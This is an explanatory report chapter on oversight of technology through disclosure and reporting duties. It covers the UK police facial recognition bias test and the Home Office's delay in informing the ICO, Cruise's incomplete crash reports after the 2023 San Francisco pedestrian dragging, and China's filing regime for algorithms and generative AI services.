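If the person in the submitted image has no photograph in the database, every candidate the software returns is the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold:

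false positive identification rate = searches that return a wrong candidate ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers: actors, extras and police cadets. It ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in its test database of about 180,000 images. Nearly all the images were real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The laboratory ran another 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database, to measure how often the software found the right person.

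| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last five columns give false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would bring up at least one wrong person about 99 times. For white women, whose rate was 0.1%, this would happen about once. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

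These errors can harm someone wrongly suggested as a suspect from an old custody photograph, but not the person in the submitted image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly suggested if the people in the submitted images had the same demographic mix as people arrested nationally. In that estimate, Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

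The error rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, so the often repeated claim that errors are 100 times more common for Asian faces than for white faces is imprecise. But the difference between white people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The rates in police work could also differ from those in the test, because the real database has a different mix of people and is about 100 times larger, which gives more chances of a wrong match. Street camera images are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs.

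### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500.

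Some of the lost leads were probably real. But if police images were like the laboratory's, most of them must have been false, because even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches in the test. Correct matches score lower when an image is blurred, so the police may have lost a larger share of theirs. Finding out would require checking a sample of the lost leads against what investigators later learned, and no such study seems to have been published.

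The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office wrote that at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. The laboratory found this rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office's statement that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" therefore seems too mild.

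### Who knew, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups |
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares draft findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of it |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
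| August 2025 | The ICO publishes an audit of two forces that use facial recognition |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

Most of the Home Office dates come from answers to Parliament by two ministers, Hanson (*Biometrics*, 2025) and Jones (*Police*, 2026). The information about the 2022 tests and the police chiefs' date comes from Wilding and Boffey.

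The day after publication, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias "last week". In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), she called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". Hanson later told Parliament that the Home Office had briefed the ICO "ahead of its publication". This is consistent with Keaney's account, but the briefing came about seven months after the final report. At the current rate, forces would have run about 175,000 searches in that time.

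Like the ICO, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members are elected to hold local forces to account, was left out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports the association's complaint that the failures "have been known for some time" without anyone telling the affected communities or leading figures in the sector.

The August audit shows that an overseer can learn little about a system's performance by examining how an organisation manages it. The ICO looked at how South Wales Police and Gwent Police governed their use of live and retrospective facial recognition. It found "a high level of assurance" in their processes and procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. The ICO (2025) warned at the time of the technology's "potential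 for discrimination and misidentification", while the Home Office already had measurements of both. The auditors may well have been right about the two forces' procedures, but a force can train its staff and keep good records while using software that is wrong more often about Black women.

### Whether the Home Office had to tell the ICO

No legal duty clearly required the Home Office to send the ICO its test results. Three existing duties come close.

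The duty of prior consultation applies before risky processing starts, but forces had already been searching the database by face for about a decade when the draft results arrived. The Home Office could also have argued that the operators' visual checks reduced the risk enough to make consultation unnecessary.

Organisations must also report serious data breaches, but a breach here means a security failure, such as lost or stolen records. Software that returns the wrong face while working normally doesn't count.

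Data protection law also requires police bodies to take appropriate steps to identify and eliminate bias, as the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) points out. Commissioning the test was such a step, but this duty does not require an organisation to report what it finds.

Equality law did prompt the test. In another parliamentary answer, Jones (2025), in *Police*, explained that the Home Office, which provides the system, had commissioned the test so that the forces using it could check that they were meeting their equality duty. That duty requires public bodies to have due regard to equality in their work, but not to send test results to the data protection regulator.

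Keaney did not accuse the Home Office of breaking the law by staying silent. The ICO can compel organisations to hand over information, but it would have had to think of asking. It had some reason to ask, because by the end of 2019 the American standards institute NIST was already examining how face recognition errors differ between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A regulator that knew of this work could have asked for every accuracy test of the British system.

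### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office responded that people make the decisions. It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every possible match, and that these safeguards were in place before the test. After the findings, police bodies reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested the new algorithm and found that police can use it at settings with no statistically significant bias.

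The laboratory's test left out human checks, so its false positive rates don't measure wrongful arrests. According to the documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

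The inspectorate's November 2026 report gives reason to doubt the human checks. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

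The replacement has also taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests early in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could use the new algorithm from 2027, nearly three years after the draft findings. Parliament's human rights committee had asked in March whether police were still using the old software and whether they could run the new one at biased settings (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026)). The second question matters because an algorithm that passes a test at one threshold may fail at another.

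### What the ICO did next

On 17 March 2026 the ICO reported on its audits of the Essex and Leicestershire forces and called on all forces to test routinely for bias. Essex had already paused its live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes an "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office about the national database. It also dates the Home Office's discovery of the bias to December 2025, but the department had discovered the bias earlier and published the finding that month.

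The ICO published its wider findings on 18 August. It audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO asked for clearer senior responsibility, better training and records, and checks on accuracy and bias. Compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

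These recommendations went to the forces, but the Home Office chose the national algorithm and held the test results. A single force would struggle to repeat a test that needed 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody photographs, but it could more easily ask the Home Office for the error rates at the threshold its officers use. The ICO does not appear to have taken enforcement action over the bias or the delay in reporting it.

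### Why regular meetings did not bring out the results

The Home Office has not publicly explained why it waited, and nothing published shows that officials intended to deceive the ICO. The division of work may be enough to explain the delay, since the ICO was auditing individual forces while the Home Office was testing the software they shared. No launch or security breach obliged anyone to raise the results at a meeting, and officials may have thought it proper to wait for a final report. They also had a reason not to hurry, because the ICO might have objected when police chiefs lowered the threshold again.

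The ICO could have made its meetings more useful by asking at every meeting which software version and threshold forces were using, what the error rates were for each group at that threshold, and what had changed since the last meeting. A general question about how facial recognition was going would have left the Home Office to decide what to mention. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, made a related suggestion to Wilding and Boffey, that the Home Office should consider how to give regulators research data and any knowledge of bias promptly.

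A law could go further and require the provider of a police system to send regulators the draft results of any accuracy or bias test within, say, 30 days of receiving them. Drafts can be wrong, but regulators can treat them as provisional. A more serious objection is that departments might commission fewer tests if every bad result went to a body that can punish them. Making the tests compulsory would largely prevent this.

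On 4 November 2026 the government promised laws requiring police technologies to pass independent tests for bias, and a new watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) does not specify who must receive the test results. The ICO had supported independent testing but opposed giving all the oversight to a single new body, because police would still have to follow data protection law. It asked for a formal right to be consulted and for written agreements on how the regulators would work together. Those agreements could include sharing test results.

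Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough resources. The details depend on a Police Reform Bill that the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

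## Driverless cars in California and the Cruise crash report

Companies need permits to run driverless cars in California, so regulators know who is operating the cars before they carry passengers. But regulators can still receive an incomplete account of a crash. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The state agency that had issued Cruise's permits learned of the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise.

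### Permits and crash reports

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them commercially. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also regulates driverless cars, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' powers as overlapping. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022.

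The permit is a strong access condition. Like China's compulsory filing of AI services, it requires a company to identify itself before launch. It is also easier to enforce than a rule about software on an official's phone, because police can see the cars and may impound any that operate under a suspended permit.

A federal order requires crash reports from the manufacturers and operators named in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of unsafe vehicles, first issued the order in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed together but need a human driver's constant attention.

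| Result of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag opening, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five days |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

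A crash must be reported only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended. The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a news story or a customer's unverified claim. Companies therefore have little room to decide for themselves which crashes count. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency defined "crash" broadly partly to limit subjective judgement.

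A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the highest daily penalty, a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum.

An earlier version, in force in October 2023, required a report of a serious crash within one day and updates after 10 and 30 days.

### What Cruise told each agency

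At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and then fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping with her underneath.

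Much of the evidence about the next day comes from a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. Cruise (2024) filed the review with the CPUC. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that an engineer had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. Managers discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, before Cruise briefed any regulator.

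| Date and time | Agency | What Cruise told or showed it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | Mayor's office | The full video, over a faulty connection |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that cut out or stopped before the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and Highway Patrol | A video, but the two sides dispute which parts it showed |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | A phone account without the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | A copy of the full video |
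| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | The one-day report, without the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without interruptions |
| 10 October | NHTSA | The ten-day report, which gave "no updates" |
| 13 October | DMV | A copy of the full video |
| 19 October | CPUC | A copy of the full video and a written answer without the dragging |
| 3 November | NHTSA | The 30-day report, which included the dragging |

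Cruise's staff planned to show the video without describing the crash and then answer questions. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the video kept failing on the presenting engineer's home connection, and at least two people recalled that he paused it at the impact and never restarted it. Several attendees remembered the engineer and a NHTSA official agreeing that a car shouldn't move with a pedestrian underneath, but neither he nor anyone else mentioned that this car had dragged one.

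An hour later the same engineer presented to the DMV, which says the video ended at the car's first stop. Most Cruise employees who attended and remembered the video said he had played all of it. An examination of his computer did not settle this. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played or tried to play the full video, but a faulty connection may well have kept the DMV from seeing the end. It also called the dispute "beside the point", because Cruise should have described the dragging in words.

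The CPUC heard about the crash by phone. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video, but a CPUC analyst denied this in a sworn statement.

City officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon. They noticed the second movement, asked for replays and got Cruise to confirm that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees at that meeting had never seen the full video before, and one of them compared seeing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning".

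Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and a faulty connection can't explain that omission. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging wrote the first draft and sent it to two lawyers who did know. Colleagues changed some of the wording, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no medical news, but the paralegal took this to mean no news of any kind and filed the same account again.

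### How the DMV found out

NHTSA was the first regulator to receive the full facts, in the copy of the video it had requested. One of its officials later told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only by watching that copy. It is unclear when NHTSA staff watched it, so the city officials may have understood what happened before NHTSA did.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the department learned of the second movement only through "discussion with another government agency". Bloomberg News' *California Stops Cruise From Operating Without Drivers* identifies that agency as NHTSA. The date of the two agencies' conversation isn't public, but on 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for video from a minute before the impact until police had the car disabled.

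Forbes had reported the dragging four days earlier, after a city supervisor, Aaron Peskin, told its reporter about it, so the DMV would probably have heard even if NHTSA had said nothing. But NHTSA had its own copy of the video, which made it a much better source than a politician's remark, and it could tell the DMV that footage was missing from the video the DMV remembered seeing.

Cruise first offered the DMV a different recording, without the lower front camera views that showed the movement most clearly. DMV officials insisted on the original with nine camera views, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a meeting on 16 October, a Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to give officials information even if they didn't ask for it.

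The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A second *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped driverless testing on similar grounds. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but this would not pause either suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could still test cars with human drivers. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city and began a recall of 950 driving systems to correct the software.

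The suspension came 22 days after the crash. On 3 October, Cruise's managers had considered grounding the fleet until engineers could fix the fault, but decided against it. If the DMV had known all the facts that morning, it could have made its own decision. Instead, it spent at least part of those three weeks finding out what had happened.

Cruise filed no written account of the crash with the DMV under its permit. It understood that the department's crash form, which has a space for a description, applied only to cars running under a testing permit. This car was running under a deployment permit, so Cruise sent only a form with insurance details. If Cruise read the rules correctly, a company had less to report to the DMV once it moved from testing to commercial service.

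The agencies could have compared accounts sooner if Cruise had been required to send all of them the same written report and video. NHTSA might have noticed on the first afternoon that the report left out part of what the video showed. The DMV and the CPUC could have noticed the omission too, without relying on a conversation between officials.

### The penalties and the question of intent

Cruise paid three penalties. NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. The CPUC settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits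 to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* adds that Cruise had to send prosecutors annual reports, and that officials credited it for its internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

The total was small for a company of this size:

$1,500,000 + $112,500 + $500,000 = $2,112,500

Bloomberg News reported on the day of the suspension that Cruise had spent $1.4 billion so far that year, or about $4.7 million a day. The penalties totaled less than half a day's spending. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, since it stopped the company's business in California and delayed its expansion. The head of the DMV had been due at Cruise's offices on the morning after the crash to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet.

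The NHTSA settlement also gave the agency more information. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet with NHTSA every quarter for two years, with an option for a third year, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add details about what the driving system had done, which might have stayed missing without the investigation.

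Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that employees had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and shown it to city officials, which would have made little sense if Cruise had been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

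Some of the firm's own evidence points the other way. One interviewee recalled hearing that, after the DMV meeting, an employee said they had "dodged a bullet". Engineers had told managers about the dragging by midday, yet nobody called the DMV back. The firm interviewed no regulators, and some former employees declined to speak to it. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted in a commentary (Stanford CIS, 2024) that the firm was still reviewing documents when it issued its report.

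Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record intended to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, at least for the written reports. It is stronger evidence than a review the company commissioned, even though a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. It doesn't establish what each employee intended in the meetings.

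Cruise contacted regulators within hours, and the agencies later punished it for what it left out, not for coming forward early. Some people at Cruise argued that the company had done more than the rules required and that regulators could have asked about the video, but a regulator can't ask about a vehicle movement it doesn't know happened.

### What crash reports leave out

California's permits don't cover driver-assistance systems, which are already in millions of privately owned cars. The federal order does, but a manufacturer can report only the crashes it hears about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars send their makers little data, so a maker may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains. Suppose two makers' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes. One maker learns of 90 from automatic data, while the other relies on complaints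 and learns of 30. The first maker's system looks three times as dangerous, although both were in the same number of crashes.

The public sees less than NHTSA does. Companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description. The dragging should have appeared in the description. Companies can also withhold other data from cities. In August 2023, two months before the crash, City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) stated that the city did not know how many driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly on its streets, because operators did not disclose the number. The city had reports of almost 600 incidents, but this record was incomplete.

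A crash count also says little about safety without the distance driven, which the federal order does not require companies to report:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven

A company with 20 crashes in 4 million miles looks safer by count than one with 60 crashes in 30 million miles, but its crash rate is higher, at five per million miles rather than two. On the day of the suspension, GM's chief executive said that Cruise's cars had far fewer collisions than human drivers. NHTSA's crash reports alone could not confirm or refute this because they did not include miles driven. The agency can get the missing figures. Its settlement required Cruise to report miles driven and the number of cars in operation, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty* (2024).

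Other dangerous events may not involve a crash. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians, it cited four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media.

### The rules since 2025

The 2025 amendment to the order gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer required them to report many minor ones. When several companies are responsible for the same car, usually only one now has to report. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about companies that fail to report.

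Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, so if NHTSA receives no report, it can't tell whether the company had no crashes or forgot to report them. Federal agencies that have no AI, by contrast, still have to report that.

The amendment also ended updates at fixed intervals, so companies now update a report when they receive materially new or different information. A five-day deadline might have given Cruise's lawyers time to check the first report against the video. But Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed, so it might not have received any new information that would prompt a later update. The order tells companies to contact NHTSA if they discover an error, but someone has to look for one. In 2023, the approaching 30-day report gave GM and Cruise's chief lawyer an occasion to correct the account.

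After receiving 14 comments, NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged. It rejected requests to add near misses, mainly because of the extra work for companies, and described the reports as an early warning system that was not designed for comparing crash rates. It estimates that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year on the current reports, roughly the work of nine full-time employees. That workload is small enough that NHTSA could also ask driverless car operators for their monthly mileage, which they presumably already record. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it, and the agency plans to turn it into a regulation.

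## China's compulsory filing of algorithms and generative AI services

Companies in China must file their public AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. App stores can turn away a company that hasn't filed, so filing works as a condition of access, like California's permits for driverless cars. Unlike the Dutch, British and American lists, which cover government AI, the Chinese system mainly covers private companies. The CAC learns about thousands of services from the filings, and the system also helps it control the information those services give people.

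### Three sets of rules

The CAC started with recommendation algorithms, which choose or rank what people see online. The rules apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). The regulations don't define these terms. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) says that in practice they cover all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones. A company therefore has less room to avoid filing by classifying its service as exempt than a Dutch ministry that rates its own systems.

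The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", meaning images, video, voices and other content that AI generates or alters. According to a translation published by CYRILLA, companies that supply the technology must file, and so must those that offer it to users. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its consumer chatbot ERNIE and another for the version it sells to businesses. The third set covers generative AI services in general.

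| | Recommendation algorithms | Synthetic content | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Who files | Providers of services that could influence the public | The same, plus suppliers of the technology | Providers of services to the public that could influence it |
| When | Within 10 working days after launch | The same | In practice, before launch |
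| What the regulator gets | Company, product and algorithm details, and a security self-assessment | The same | The same, plus documents on the model and a chance to test it |
| What the public gets | A short description and a filing number | The same | Basic details and a filing number |

The 2023 measures refer to the 2022 procedure, which lets a company file after launch. But regulators have added a separate filing for generative models, with tests before launch. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of this filing. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024 told Bit Wise that the 2022 procedure was largely a formality and the filing for generative models was much harder.

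Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only have to register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, though Zhang may be right about products that need only the first filing.

### How a chatbot gets its number

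Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot. The procedure has kept changing, and the lawyers contradicted each other on some points, but a typical filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company files its algorithm on the CAC's website. It supplies its business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, and details of the product, such as monthly users and protections for children.
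2. It completes a security self-assessment. The CAC has seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. Recommendation systems have to address bias and manipulation, while generative AI services have to address national security, misinformation and harmful output.
3. It makes the second filing, for the model, through the CAC's provincial office. It adds a longer self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
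4. It gives the provincial office accounts for testing the chatbot. Some lawyers said the CAC pays outside agencies to run these tests.
5. If the testers don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
6. The CAC accepts the filing and publishes the number. The company can launch, but it must report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

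It isn't clear whether the company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask. If a company's app only calls a model the CAC has already accepted, the company follows an easier process and registers the app with a local office.

Since 2025, a national standard has been the benchmark for the second filing. It requires checks on training data and monitoring of the model's output after launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* and doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

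### How many services have filed

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022 (Sheehan and Du, *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, 2022). By November 2025, Pi and colleagues had counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. About 87% of the entries concerned generative AI, and 76% of the organisations had only one entry.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) keeps separate counts of generative AI services that have completed the second filing and apps that have registered locally. Its latest totals are in its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier figures come from Bit Wise, from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and from the business news outlet Yicai, in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

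| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These totals shouldn't be added to the 5,822 entries, because a chatbot may need both an algorithm filing and a model filing. In the 22 months to October 2026, the number of filed services rose about fourfold and the number of registered apps about ninefold. Registration, the easier route, probably spares regulators a lot of testing, since many new apps run on models that regulators have already examined.

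The CAC doesn't publish how many services should have filed, so its totals give no coverage figure. The Chinese technology news outlet 36kr made a rough independent count in May 2024. It estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45%, or 137, had completed a filing. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 had filed or needed to, coverage was higher:

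137 ÷ (305 − 60) = 56%

The other 44% may include models still in testing and models that companies used only internally, so this figure doesn't show how many companies broke the rules.

### App stores as checkpoints

The fines are small. Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and a temporary suspension of updates to its service. A company that files false information loses its filing and, in serious cases, faces the same fine and suspension. Pi and colleagues add that some cases can lead to forced takedowns or criminal charges.

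App stores probably do more to make companies file. The rules on synthetic content, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, require stores to check whether a service has completed its security assessment and filing. Stores must also act against apps that break the rules, such as by removing them. A regulator would struggle to watch thousands of small developers, but it can supervise a few large stores, which see each app before users can download it.

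On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023). The store told the developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and referred them to the synthetic content rules. The removals therefore enforced broader licensing requirements as well as the filing duty. Some stores have since begun requiring a filing number before they list an app.

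App stores' checks have had gaps. Huawei added a dedicated check of generative AI filings to its app store during a government campaign in 2026, more than three years after the rules made stores responsible. App stores also can't stop someone from offering an unfiled chatbot on a website.

Users and competitors can notice a missing filing number and report it, because companies must display the number prominently and link to the published entry. The November 2026 notice also directs operators of apps already online to name the filed model they use and show its number. Checking a number is harder than it should be because the CAC publishes algorithm filings in batches of Word documents and offers no searchable list.

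Some local governments reward companies for filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file.

### What enforcement looks like

The CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI in April 2026, and the first problem on its list was failure to file or register models. The CAC also opened a special channel for public complaints. In Beijing, officials combined platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and tips, and had some apps taken down. By July, authorities across the country had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

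The 14,000 figure covers more than unfiled services. The campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and Xinhua gives no separate total for each. If even a tenth of the products had failed to file, they would have outnumbered all the services that had completed the second filing by that June.

Individual cases are also hard to classify. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports that regulators in the city of Chongqing penalised four AI providers for breaking the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law. In December 2025 they penalised another Chongqing platform whose chatbot had produced banned material. Its operator had failed to set up the required security and content moderation systems, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity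 lapses, illegal content* (2025). A filing number alone would not have protected the operator, because the case concerned what the chatbot said.

### What the filings reveal

The published entries can contain little that an outsider couldn't have guessed. Sheehan and Du cite the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network. It describes an algorithm that adds up measures of popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

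The CAC gets considerably more information. Sheehan and Du studied the system's user manual and found that companies must name their training data sets, state where the data came from and disclose whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that companies have to hand over their code. The generative AI measures also require companies to help with inspections and regulators to keep trade secrets confidential, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) explains.

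Officials may not be able to use the information they receive. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language. Pi and colleagues could not establish how officials verify the technical documents or whether they have the capacity to do so. Test accounts partly make up for this, because an official can judge a chatbot's answers without understanding how the model works.

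Filings can give early notice of a company. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, first appeared in the list published in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. But it still had only two entries in November 2025, so readers could learn from the list that DeepSeek existed, but little about what it was building.

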